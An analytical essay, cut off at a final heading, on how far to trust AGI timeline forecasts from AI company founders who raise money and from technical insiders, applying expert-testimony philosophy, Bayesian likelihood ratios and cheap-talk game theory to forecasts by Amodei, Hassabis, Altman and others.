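# Weighing AI Forecasts from People Raising Money and from Technical Insiders

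## Who makes these forecasts and what the dispute is about

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated ability. The ability people name most often is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, although forecasters define it differently. Many of the best-known timelines come from a small group of chief executives, founders and researchers at the companies that build the most capable systems, or from people who recently left them. They know the technology better than almost anyone, but many of them also gain money, staff or influence when others believe that AGI is close, so people disagree sharply about what their forecasts are worth.

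Interviews that Dario Amodei gave at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 show the difficulty. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He told CNBC that within two to three years AI could amount to "a country of geniuses" in a data centre, better than people at nearly every task, according to *Anthropic CEO makes AGI predictions*, a summary by Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers. Windows Central reported that he made a similar claim to the Wall Street Journal, that AI could surpass human abilities "in almost everything" over the same period. He expressed some uncertainty. In The Decoder's account, he was "relatively confident" and his doubts were "greatly reduced".

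Two weeks earlier, Bloomberg's *Anthropic in Talks to Raise Funding at $60 Billion Value* (2025) had reported that the company was in advanced talks to raise $2 billion. Anthropic's revenue was then about $875 million a year, so the proposed valuation was nearly seventy times revenue. An investor who pays that much is counting on growth over the next several years, the period Amodei was describing at Davos.

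### Sales pitch or early warning

One response is to treat the forecast as advertising and ignore it. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, that the companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Kersting thinks the companies' warnings serve the same end, because a company that calls its product too dangerous for anyone else to run is both boasting about the product and making everyone dependent on its maker. If he is right, the usual defence of the executives, that no salesman would frighten his own customers, fails.

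The most extreme version of the argument doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest. A chief executive halfway through a funding round can hardly announce that he expects progress to stall. If Amodei would have said roughly the same thing whether the models in his laboratory were good or disappointing, listeners can learn nothing about the models from his statement.

Barfield cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which over three-quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. This supports the sceptics less than it appears to, because Amodei's forecast did not depend on current approaches being enough, and the laboratories had just added a new one.

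The opposite response starts from the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, introduced the first of these, o1 and o3, late in 2024. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) recounts that they made a large impression both inside and outside the AI companies. People who build such systems see results before they are public, along with the experiments behind them. On this view, an outsider who discounts what insiders say because insiders are paid discards the earliest evidence available.

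That habit has misled outsiders and eminent critics before. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. The following year, GPT-4 could correctly answer a question about this. Amodei's own record is mixed, but Fortune (2026) judged him largely accurate about capabilities, less so about their effects, and "worth paying attention to". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI futures at Cambridge, made a more modest case to Barfield, which requires only that the forecast have a fair chance of being right. He said that AGI would be the biggest thing ever to happen, even if the executives are too optimistic and it comes much later, and that people would put some time into planning if there were a chance of another giant pandemic, or of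 aliens arriving by 2030.

Anthropic was raising money and reasoning models had just appeared, so the timing of the Davos interviews fits either explanation. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and whom Wiblin describes as normally more circumspect, was also saying at about that time that AGI was probably three to five years away. Google funds his laboratory, so he had no outside investors to win over. This slightly favours the new models over fundraising as the explanation, but only slightly, because Google was competing for the same engineers and customers.

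Ó hÉigeartaigh offers another possible explanation, which is that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies betting on them. Such people would sincerely give early dates, and would have done so before seeing anything confidential.

### Stakes and finishing lines

In this report, a speaker has a conflict of interest if they gain from being believed, whether or not the claim is true. The gain can be a higher share price, a larger research budget or a better reputation. A fundraiser is a person whose company is seeking or depends on outside investment. A technical insider builds frontier AI, or did so recently, and has seen evidence that the public has not. The same person can be both a fundraiser and a technical insider.

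The forecasters are predicting very different milestones, which matters when comparing their dates. Amodei regards "AGI" as largely a marketing term and prefers "powerful AI", meaning systems that exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to Kanchwala in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has forecast a narrower milestone, an AI that trains its own successor without help. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has lately talked about the "singularity", a point past which AI advances too fast for people to follow or control. Sanders (2026) points out in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that the singularity has no agreed threshold.

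Because of this muddle, two companies that may hardly disagree about what the machines can do have given different dates for AGI. In September 2026 OpenAI said its new model, GPT-6 Astra, marked the start of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). The following month Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, was putting AGI two or three years away, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026).

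The table gives recent forecasts from people on several sides of the argument. Quotation marks enclose the speaker's own words, and the rest is paraphrase.

| Speaker | Forecast | Date and source | Role | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Humanity is "on the eve of the singularity"; no date given | December 2026, Sanders | Chief executive of OpenAI | OpenAI depends on outside investors |
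| Dario Amodei | Powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws hold for "only a year or two longer" | June 2026, his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Chief executive and co-founder of Anthropic | Founder of a company that went public in November 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI in two to three years | October 2026, 24matins | Co-founder and head of Google DeepMind; Nobel laureate | Works for Google, which funds the laboratory |
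| Elon Musk | AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | January 2026, on stage at Davos | Founder of xAI | xAI raised $6 billion in late 2024, according to Bloomberg |
| Jack Clark | "More likely than not" that by the end of 2028 an AI can build a better version of itself unaided; he puts it at 60% or more | 2026, Axios | Co-founder of Anthropic; heads its research and policy institute | Founder of the same company as Amodei |
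| Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | Dates one to two years later than in their first model | January 2026, Wiblin | Former OpenAI researcher; co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* | Runs a non-profit with no AI product to sell |
| Yann LeCun | "Not going to get to human-level AI by just scaling up LLMs" | February 2025, Barfield | Then chief AI scientist at Meta | Has since founded a start-up that pursues a different approach |
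| Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu | "AGI is still 30 years away" (the title of their interview) | 2025, Wiblin | Researchers on AI trends | Founders of a start-up that aims to automate work |

The scaling laws in Amodei's forecast are the observed pattern that AI models improve predictably as their makers use more computing power. "LLMs" are large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. In *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo's group published in 2025, AI takes over AI research entirely during 2027, although the group already expected this to happen later in reality. Wiblin explains that the group has since pushed its dates later because its first model left out the tendency of improvements to get harder to find as a field advances.

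The sceptics' two statements are the oldest in the table and predate the progress of 2026, so the sceptics may think differently by now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026 because AI now does part of the work of building the next AI. If he is right, a forecast from early 2025 and one from last autumn were made in rather different situations.

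### Why sorting the speakers does not work

Amodei is both a technical insider and a fundraiser, so readers cannot separate the two groups and simply believe the insiders. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that he has worked in AI since 2014 and on its risks since 2016. In November 2026, the month that essay appeared, he was also the public face of Anthropic's share sale and appeared in its roadshow video for investors. He forecast in the video that in less than ten years AI could leave four diseases no longer major unsolved problems for medicine, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable*. In an October 2024 essay, he had made a similar timeline conditional on powerful AI arriving first, and an investor needs that condition to know when the ten years begin.

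Within a few weeks, the same man described the rewards of fast progress to investors and asked legislators to limit its speed. A listener who trusts scientists and discounts chief executives can't tell in which role he is speaking. If Kersting is right that alarm is also good for business, the request for limits doesn't rule out a commercial motive.

Clark's case is similar. His job is public benefit, and his forecast is more specific than Altman's because it gives a date and a probability. Axios nonetheless called the announcement around it "a positioning play" for a company that has built its brand on responsibility. It added that this did not make the admission less real, and both points seem fair.

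Forecasters' financial interests do not neatly match their dates either. Kokotajlo has no AI system to sell, yet his group's forecasts have been among the earliest. Erdil and Besiroglu put AGI decades away, though their start-up could presumably raise money more easily if investors expected it soon. LeCun now has a company of his own, and his doubts about language models suit its interests. On Metaculus, a site where the public makes and scores forecasts, the expected arrival of AGI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later, by Wiblin's account. Most of those forecasters have nothing to sell, and they expected AGI later than the laboratory heads did but far sooner than the sceptics who put it 30 years away. Kokotajlo's forecasts are evidence against the theory that early dates only reflect fundraising, and the Metaculus forecasts are weaker evidence against it.

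Changes of date need the same care. In January 2025 Hassabis's forecast was three to five years, which meant 2028 to 2030. 24matins presents his newer forecast, 2028 or perhaps 2029, as a shortening. He has dropped the last year of his range, but most of the rest of the apparent shift comes from time passing. Amodei's window has moved slightly later. Two to three years from Davos runs from January 2027 to January 2028, while "a year or two" from June 2026 runs from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

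Since the speaker's type settles so little, a reader has to put the questions to each claim separately:

- What would have to exist, and by when, for the claim to be right? "Almost everything" at Davos might or might not include work done with the hands, and the answer could move the date by years.
- Would the speaker have said the same thing if the evidence had been worse? Amodei in the middle of a funding round very possibly would have. Kokotajlo's group did say something different once it found a fault in its model.
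- Does the forecast rest on anything the speaker has seen and others have not? Amodei's argument from scaling laws, in Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, appeals to more than a decade of evidence, much of it published. His later remark about the summer's acceleration leans more on what happens inside the companies.
- How have this person's earlier dates turned out, on the terms in which they were first stated?
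- What could someone with no access to the company observe, before the date arrives, that would count for or against it? OpenAI expects that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing "a significant fraction" of its research. Unless the company says how it measures the fraction, only OpenAI will be able to tell whether that happened.

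## How much a statement from an interested source should change your mind

Philosophers have studied the more general problem of how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence a layperson might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts' competence (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He doesn't think any of these settles the matter. Most are also harder to apply to AGI forecasts than to ordinary expert claims.

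A layperson can seldom check the premises of an expert's argument or judge how strongly they support its conclusion. Goldman thinks a layperson can still learn something by watching experts debate. If one answers every objection and the other repeatedly fails to, the first probably knows more. But he warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor guide, because coaching can produce them. A chief executive who has spent months pitching to investors will sound fluent at Davos whether or not the forecast is good.

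Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it looks. Goldman uses probability theory to show that followers who believe whatever their guru believes add no evidence beyond the guru's own word. The same is true of a second expert who repeats the first one's opinion only 80% of the time, if the second is just as likely to repeat it when it is false as when it is true. The second expert's agreement counts only if they would have been more likely to disagree if the first were wrong, perhaps because they ran a separate experiment or looked for holes in the first one's reasoning. Credentials have a similar weakness, since Goldman points out that authorities certify people who have learned the methods and facts the authorities already accept.

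Goldman suspects that track records are the best of the five kinds of evidence, although it is hard to see how people can check an expert's record in a field they can't judge. He answers that people may later be able to settle a question easily even if they can't judge it today. In 2000 hardly anyone could have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether there is one. The dates in AGI forecasts will also arrive, but companies that define AGI differently may not agree on whether it has been achieved.

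Goldman says an expert's interests are often among the easiest facts to find out about them. If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, he argues, the other deserves more trust. He cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He worries more about interests that a whole field shares. Researchers who compete with other fields for money may habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders, and an outsider who asks a second researcher in the same field will hear the same overstatement. A university scientist who owns no shares in an AI company may still get larger grants when AGI looks close.

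### Working out the size of the change

Goldman's rule about interests helps a listener identify the better witness, but not decide how far to believe either one. That decision requires the likelihood ratio, which Goldman also uses in his argument about gurus. The ratio is the probability that the speaker would make the statement if the claim were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if the claim were false. A 2025 economics lecture at MIT gives the example of an employer who asks job applicants whether they are good workers. Good and bad applicants all say yes, so the ratio is 1 and the employer learns nothing.

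By Bayes' rule, the odds after hearing the statement equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will reach a well-defined milestone by a stated date, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The reader then hears from either a founder who is raising money or a researcher with much less at stake. The probabilities in the second and third columns below are invented for illustration, as nobody has measured them for real founders or researchers.

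| Statement | Chance of hearing it if the claim is true | Chance of hearing it if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Reader's belief moves from 20% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder says "soon" | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 23% |
| Researcher says "soon" | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 47% |
| Founder says "not soon" | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Researcher says "not soon" | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.375 | 9% |

Suppose the claim is true in 200 of 1,000 such situations. The founder says "soon" in 190 of those 200, but also in 640 of the other 800, so 190 of her 830 announcements are correct, or 23%. The researcher says "soon" only 300 times and is correct 140 times, or 47%.

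When the milestone is close, the founder is more likely than the researcher to say so, so she can point to an impressive list of correct predictions. But she also predicts milestones that don't arrive, and admirers who count only her successes will overlook those errors.

If the founder says "not soon", however, the reader's estimate should drop to 6%, lower than if the researcher had said it. Statements against interest get special weight because a speaker who says something that harms her own interests has probably been persuaded by the evidence. Such statements are rare, and a founder who has lost faith may be more likely to stop giving dates than to announce a late one. If so, her silence is weak evidence for a late date.

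How far the reader should move depends heavily on the founder's 0.80, the chance that she would say "soon" even if it were false. If she would say "soon" 95% of the time whether or not it was true, the reader should stay at 20%. If she would say it only half the time when it was false, the reader should go to 32%. People who dismiss the executives and people who defend them mostly disagree about this number, though they seldom put it that way.

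### What can get through when talk is free

Economists have tried to work out how much information a biased speaker's statements contain, given the speaker's motives. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model, which covers cheap talk, meaning statements that are free to make, bind nobody and can't be verified.

In the simplest version, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. For AI timelines, 0 means that AGI is as far off as anyone thinks possible, and 1 means that it is about to arrive. The speaker knows the number and the listener doesn't. After hearing her, the listener makes an estimate, and his loss is the square of his error, so his best estimate is the average of the values he still thinks possible. The speaker wants his estimate to be too high by an amount b, the bias. Her loss is the square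 of the distance between his estimate and that target, so she doesn't want him to overestimate by more than b.

Suppose the bias is 0.05 and the listener believes exact figures. A speaker who knows that the truth is 0.50 will report 0.55. If the listener understands her motive and subtracts 0.05, she will report 0.60, and he will subtract more, so no exact figure remains credible. A rough statement can be credible because, to exaggerate, she would have to move up a whole category, which might raise his estimate more than she wants.

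The categories have to satisfy one condition. A speaker whose truth lies exactly on the boundary between two categories must be indifferent between them, or speakers near the boundary would switch. Her preferred estimate (the truth plus b) must therefore lie halfway between the two estimates the listener would form, which are the midpoints of the categories. In lecture notes for an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, works this through and gets an equation that amounts to a simple rule:

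length of a category = length of the category below it + 4b

With a bias of 0.05, each category is 0.20 longer than the one below. Three categories fit between 0 and 1, with lengths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53 and boundaries near 0.13 and 0.47. A fourth won't fit, because even if the lowest had no length, the four would add up to 1.2. The listener can therefore distinguish at most three messages, roughly "far off", "some way off" and "soon", and his estimates after hearing them are 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73.

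The same rule gives the results for larger biases. The last column shows how much the best available set of messages reduces the listener's average squared error.

| Bias | Most messages he can distinguish | Boundaries | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

A listener can still learn a lot from a source with a moderate conflict of interest. At a bias of 0.05, the source's statement removes four-fifths of the listener's error. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the statement conveys no information, because the source's statements can no longer separate even two categories. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and repaired mistakes in Crawford and Sobel's original proof that such categories exist, but the theorem itself was correct.

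The widest category is always at the end the speaker favours. A founder who wants to seem close to AGI would never say "far off" unless it was true, so listeners can take those words fairly exactly. Founders whose true position is only middling also say "soon", and at a bias of 0.05 that word covers more than half of all the possibilities. Smith, in *Cheap Talk*, a Stanford lecture on what companies disclose to investors, notes that a firm in this model gives more precise information when it is doing badly. When it is doing well, investors hear something like "the project is going well".

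A statement is vague in this sense if a listener can infer little from it, even if its wording is exact. Messages in the model have no fixed meaning, and Smith remarks that firms might as well say "tea" or "coffee" if investors knew how to interpret it. If every founder in the upper half of the scale would name a date in 2027, investors who hear "June 2027" learn only that the founder is somewhere in the upper half. Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024) point out in *Bayesian Bullshit* that the standard model therefore contains no liars, since people can lie only if they share an understanding of what words mean.

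A listener who knows the size of the speaker's bias is not fooled on average, but he is less well informed. Wolitzky explains that, with these preferences, both of them would prefer the more informative outcome. A founder with a reputation for hype, for example, loses the ability to make herself believed when she has something to report. The listener is more exposed if he has to make a yes-or-no decision. In Smith's example, the listener would act only if the truth were above 0.5. A speaker with a bias of 0.05 also gets him to act when the truth is between 0.45 and 0.5, so he acts 55% of the time instead of 50%. An investor deciding whether to join a funding round is in about this position.

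All of this assumes that the speaker would consider some level of belief too high. Smith also considers a speaker who only wants the highest price she can get, and in that case her statements convey no information. If two messages led to different prices, every speaker would choose the one with the higher price, so investors would stop distinguishing them. This formalizes the complaint that an executive in a funding round would forecast rapid progress whatever the laboratory's results. Whether it applies to a given founder depends on whether being believed too much could hurt her, for example because investors who expect AGI next year may be furious if it doesn't arrive.

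### Admissions and comparisons

When the bias is 0.20, the speaker can usefully convey only that the truth lies in the lowest tenth of the scale. Wolitzky explains that because everyone knows the speaker would like to push the estimate up, the speaker can credibly "confess" to the worst case. This is a separate argument for the low figure given to the founder's "not soon" in the first table.

In practice, it is hard to tell which statements serve the speaker's interest. An AI company's warning about its own product looks like an admission, but if Kersting is right, it also advertises the product. A chief executive who says that today's models fall well short of AGI might be admitting to disappointing results or explaining to investors why the company needs another $10 billion. It helps to ask who the intended audience was and what the speaker wanted from them.

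Comparisons can be informative even from someone who will say anything to make a sale. Wolitzky describes a result by the economists Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, in which a seller has two products and a buyer will take at most one. The seller doesn't care which one the buyer takes, so the buyer can believe her when she says which is better, whereas praising both would achieve nothing. In their example, the comparison raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds, and both the buyer and the seller are better off.

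For the same reason, a founder's ranking of what AI will do first, such as software engineering before laboratory biology, may deserve more trust than the dates attached to it, but not if the company sells coding tools. Wolitzky himself doubts how robust such results are, because even a slight preference for one product could determine what the seller says.

### Exaggeration, optimism and selection

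An interest can affect forecasts in several ways, and the likelihood ratio doesn't distinguish them. A founder may knowingly exaggerate. She may sincerely believe AGI will come early because she wants it to. Or she may have become a founder because she already expected AGI early, so the money didn't change her opinion. Each of these makes founders more likely to say "soon" when AGI is not near, but they call for different corrections.

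When a speaker exaggerates deliberately, the reader has to work out what she really believes. Srivastava and colleagues describe a liar as someone who knows the truth and consciously seeks to conceal it. Few founders fit that description exactly, because nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Founders probably more often give only the early end of their range. One who privately expects AGI between 2028 and 2040 can say it could come "as early as 2028" without saying anything false. A reader can correct for this by asking for her middle and late estimates. It also helps to look at what she says and does when she isn't selling, or when exaggeration would hurt her.

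None of that works on a sincere optimist, who would give the same date in private and bet her savings on it. A reader who suspects her of lying might search for a private message that contradicts her public statements, find none, and wrongly conclude that her date is sound. Goldman notes that interests can make experts less accurate even when they are honest, and Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts are open to pretty much the same cognitive biases as novices. The optimist's record is a better guide. If the things she forecast have usually taken twice as long as she expected, a forecast of three years is a reason to plan for about six.

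Selection can make testimony worthless even when nobody is biased or dishonest. Ó hÉigeartaigh's point about who joins the AI companies is an example. Suppose that 1,000 engineers study the evidence, each as accurate as the researcher in the first table, so that 700 of them conclude that AGI is close if it is, and 200 do if it isn't. Everyone who reaches that conclusion starts an AI company, and everyone else finds other work. A journalist who interviews founders will hear that AGI is close from all of them, whether or not it is, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The number of founders, 700 or 200, would be useful evidence, but the journalist can't learn it from a single interview.

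To correct for selection, a reader can look for people who saw similar evidence and chose differently, including those who turned down jobs at AI companies or left them. Surveying a whole profession helps somewhat, although people who expected little from AI may never have entered it. A founder's changes of mind are also better evidence than her original opinion. She was already an optimist when she first predicted a date, so her optimism alone can't explain why she later moved it.

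### Profit does not make a claim false

Kersting's point about the companies' investments gives us reason to expect them to forecast early dates whatever the evidence. Some critics go further and commit a fallacy that logicians call an appeal to motive, concluding that the forecasts are wrong because the speakers profit from them.

A speaker's interest can make her statement worthless as evidence for a claim, but it doesn't make the statement evidence against the claim. In the first table, the founder's interest makes her more likely to say "soon" when it is false. As that probability rises from 0.80 towards 0.95, the likelihood ratio falls towards 1, and the reader's belief falls from 23% towards the 20% it started at, but no lower.

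The founder's statement would count against the claim only if she were more likely to say "soon" when the claim was false than when it was true. This is possible, because a company with disappointing results may need money more urgently, and so promise more, than a company whose products are selling well. But a critic who believes this has to show that struggling companies do make bolder forecasts, not just that the founder owns shares.

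The fallacy is tempting because a reader often should lower his belief when he learns that a source has an interest. Suppose he mistakes the founder for the researcher and raises his estimate to 47%. When he discovers that she is raising money, he should drop to 23%. He is only withdrawing confidence that he shouldn't have had, but it feels like finding evidence against AGI.

A speaker's motive matters even less when the speaker offers an argument that others can check. Amodei's shares in Anthropic don't weaken his argument from the scaling laws, but his motive may still affect which results he mentions. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, describes a family of models in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie. Similarly, an investor presentation can leave out unfavorable charts even if every chart it includes is accurate.

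The same reasoning applies to the optimists' critics. A reader might discount LeCun's doubts about language models because they suit his start-up, but would be wrong to become more confident in language models for that reason.

### Where the models fit badly

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener knows exactly how biased the speaker is, but a reader of AI forecasts has to guess. If a reader thinks a founder is equally likely to be as candid as the researcher in the first table or to say "soon" 95% of the time regardless, his estimate after hearing "soon" should be 26%. That is lower than 33%, the average of the 47% and 20% he would reach if he knew which kind of founder she was. The average is too high because the word "soon" is also evidence about the founder. A candid founder says it 30% of the time and an indiscriminate one 95%, so once he hears it, there is a 76% chance that he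 is listening to the indiscriminate one.

The basic model also covers only a single conversation, whereas executives speak in public for years. A speaker who wants people to believe her next forecast has a reason to be careful with this one. Smith mentions the loss of future credibility as a reason a manager might want a high share price, but not too high. He adds that a proper treatment would model this directly and include some speakers who are simply honest. Concern for credibility is a weak restraint when speakers are rewarded before anyone can check their forecasts. Buyers of Anthropic's shares will have paid long before anyone can score a forecast for 2028. A speaker can also build trust with accurate short-range forecasts and then use it to make a misleading long-range one more believable.

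Speakers also usually have some reason not to lie. Kartik treats cheap talk, where nothing directly discourages lying, as one end of a continuum. Speakers may face later penalties or just dislike lying, and either can make their statements more informative. Investor lawsuits are one such penalty, but Smith sees limits to them. Investors who sue have to show that they relied on a statement and lost money as a result. If the market had already discounted the exaggeration, there may be no loss to show, and many managers have liability insurance anyway.

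Speakers often have more than one audience, too. Smith describes a 1994 model by the accounting scholar Frank Gigler of a firm that must raise money while it faces a competitor. Investors pay more if they think demand for the product is strong, but the same news leads the competitor to produce more. Neither would learn anything from a private conversation with the firm, because it would always tell investors that demand was strong and the competitor that it was weak. A public statement reaches both, so it can be informative. An AI company that forecasts powerful systems within two years may similarly please investors but invite regulation. The risk of regulation makes the forecast more credible only if the company wants to avoid regulation, and Kersting's view of the warnings gives some reason to doubt that it does.

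Finally, the speaker in the model knows the truth, but no founder knows when AGI will arrive. Even if a reader could remove all the bias from a founder's forecast, the honest guess that remained could still be wrong by a decade.

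## What people raising money gain and lose by their forecasts

How often a founder says "soon" when it isn't true should depend on what she gains by naming an early date and what she loses if she is wrong.

The most obvious gain is capital. Investors in AI companies are paying mainly for revenue that does not exist yet. In early 2025 CFG's *Beyond the AI hype*, a primer for policymakers, put the value of software companies at about 12 times their revenue, AI start-ups at about 30 times and OpenAI at about 46. For OpenAI to match the multiple for software companies at the same valuation, its revenue would have had to nearly quadruple. A forecast that AGI will arrive soon gives investors a reason to expect that growth. Altman wrote in February 2025 that systems pointing towards AGI "are coming into view", and Barfield notes that predictions like this help justify spending hundreds of billions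 of dollars on computing hardware and energy.

Experienced investors know this and presumably assume that founders will reach AGI later than they say. But as in Crawford and Sobel's model, that adjustment itself gives founders a reason to exaggerate, because investors will think a founder who gives her honest estimate is further from AGI than she believes she is. A whole industry could therefore give early dates even if no investor were fooled.

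Forecasting an early date for AGI also helps with hiring. When Anthropic raised money in May 2026, Neil Mehta of the investment firm Greenoaks praised it for having researchers who believe their jobs there are the most important work they will ever do, according to Anthropic (2026). He was counting the staff's belief as one of the company's assets, and that belief would be harder to sustain if they expected AGI in 2060. Researchers who own shares also gain financially from early dates, much as founders do. In February 2026 Anthropic arranged for current and former employees to sell $5 billion to $6 billion of their shares, according to Sacra, which tracks private companies.

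Customers who expect AI to do most office work within three years have a reason to sign contracts now, before their competitors do. Markets already react strongly to AI companies' announcements. Caproasia, a financial news site, attributes a $285 billion fall in the shares of financial and software companies to a single Anthropic product announcement in February 2026. The announcement wasn't a forecast, but the fall suggests that many people act on claims about what AI will replace.

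Politicians pay attention too. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter about the risk of extinction from AI. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, recounts that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the letter's words that September. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States.

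### What an early date can cost

A missed date ought to embarrass a founder the next time she asks for money, but AGI forecasts take so long to come due that she can raise money several times first. Since Amodei gave his forecast at Davos, Anthropic has completed four funding rounds and a public offering, and the window he predicted does not open until January 2027.

Promises about the near future are riskier to break. On the day of the May funding round, Anthropic said it expected to offer its Mythos-class models to all customers "in the coming weeks", according to Fortune (2026). Until then it had given only selected users access to Mythos, which is unusually good at hacking. Customers could tell within a couple of months whether Anthropic had kept its promise. A founder who wants to be both trusted and exciting therefore has reason to make bolder forecasts about 2028 than about next month.

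Forecasting early dates can also frighten people. In September 2026, *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described AI as "underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory" and reported that fear of it was spreading rapidly. Frightened voters may demand strict laws, and a company that expects its product to outdo Nobel laureates within two years would find it hard to convince legislators that the product needs no special rules. Securities law also discourages some exaggeration, at least in a prospectus.

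These losses probably restrain an individual founder less than they should. She receives the money, the recruits and the publicity soon after she speaks. If her forecast helps bring about a strict law, the law comes years later and burdens her competitors as much as it does her.

### Forecasts beside funding rounds

If founders use forecasts to raise money, their boldest statements might cluster around funding rounds, and at first sight they do. The table's figures for OpenAI and SpaceX come from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

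| Forecast | Nearby funding event |
|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2025: AI better than people at almost everything in two to three years | Same month: Anthropic in talks to raise $2 billion at a valuation of $60 billion |
| Musk, January 2026: AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Next month: xAI merges with SpaceX, whose value rises from $800 billion to $1.25 trillion |
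| Amodei, June 2026: powerful AI likely if the scaling laws hold for "only a year or two longer" | Previous month: Anthropic raises $65 billion at $965 billion |
| OpenAI, September 2026: its new model begins the "AGI era" | OpenAI is preparing to go public, after a $122 billion round in March at $852 billion |
| Amodei, November 2026: AI could leave four diseases no longer major unsolved problems in under ten years | Same month: Anthropic goes public |

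These companies raise money so often that the pattern is less damning than it looks. After the talks of January 2025, Anthropic completed a round in March and raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion in September (Anthropic, 2025). Caproasia also lists an investment of up to $15 billion by Nvidia and Microsoft in November, and reports of a further raise in January 2026. A $30 billion round followed in February, then the May round and the public offering in November.

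In 17 of the 23 months from January 2025 to November 2026, Anthropic had a funding event that month, the month before or the month after. A forecast made on a random date would therefore have fallen that close to a funding event about 74% of the time. Even if Amodei timed every forecast to suit a round, the likelihood ratio favoring deliberate over random timing would be only 1 divided by 0.74, or about 1.35, for each forecast near a funding event. The table also includes only prominent forecasts, and journalists may cover a forecast more prominently when the speaker's company is in the news for raising money.

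The dates Amodei forecast are more informative than when he made the forecasts. Between January 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic's valuation rose sixteenfold. If he were adjusting his forecast to the amount of money he needed, he might have brought it forward. Instead, he moved his window about half a year later. The wait he described also shortened, from two to three years to one to two years after seventeen months, whereas a salesman might have kept it the same. The two statements used different wording and the second was conditional, so this is only mild evidence that he means what he says.

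### Does a company that needs money give earlier dates?

Google DeepMind's parent company can fund its research with profits from other businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic have had to persuade outsiders to fund theirs. If needing to raise money leads people to predict earlier dates, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind should predict later ones than Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

In January 2025, the midpoint of Hassabis's range was about a year and a half later than Amodei's. The gap is about a year and a quarter between the dates in the forecasts Amodei made in June 2026 and Hassabis made in October. Altman has given no recent date, but his company says that the AGI era has already begun, which is earlier than either man's forecast.

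Three companies are too few to show much, however. If the order were pure chance, DeepMind would come last one time in three. Even a theory that guaranteed DeepMind would come last would have a likelihood ratio of only 3, enough to move a reader from 50% to 75%. Leaving out OpenAI, because it gave no date, reduces the ratio to 2 and the reader's belief to 67%. Amodei and Hassabis have each repeated their forecasts many times, but those forecasts still come from the same two companies.

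Those figures are also too generous, because the companies differ in other ways. Hassabis had a reputation for caution, and he and Amodei are forecasting different things. DeepMind also faces financial pressure. It presumably competes with Google's other divisions for computing power, and Google has shareholders.

The most serious problem, which Ó hÉigeartaigh raises, is that people's beliefs about AI influence whether they join these companies. Somebody who believes powerful AI is two years off has an excellent reason to start a company and raise $65 billion right away, so founders might give earlier dates than employees even if the need for money didn't affect what they say.

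A better test would follow the same people as their need for money changed. Anthropic now has the proceeds of its public offering, so researchers could check whether Amodei's forecast dates move later, although he will still have a share price to think about. They could also compare the forecasts of a few hundred AI start-ups shortly before and after they raised money, which would be more informative than more argument about three famous men.

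### Warnings as advertising

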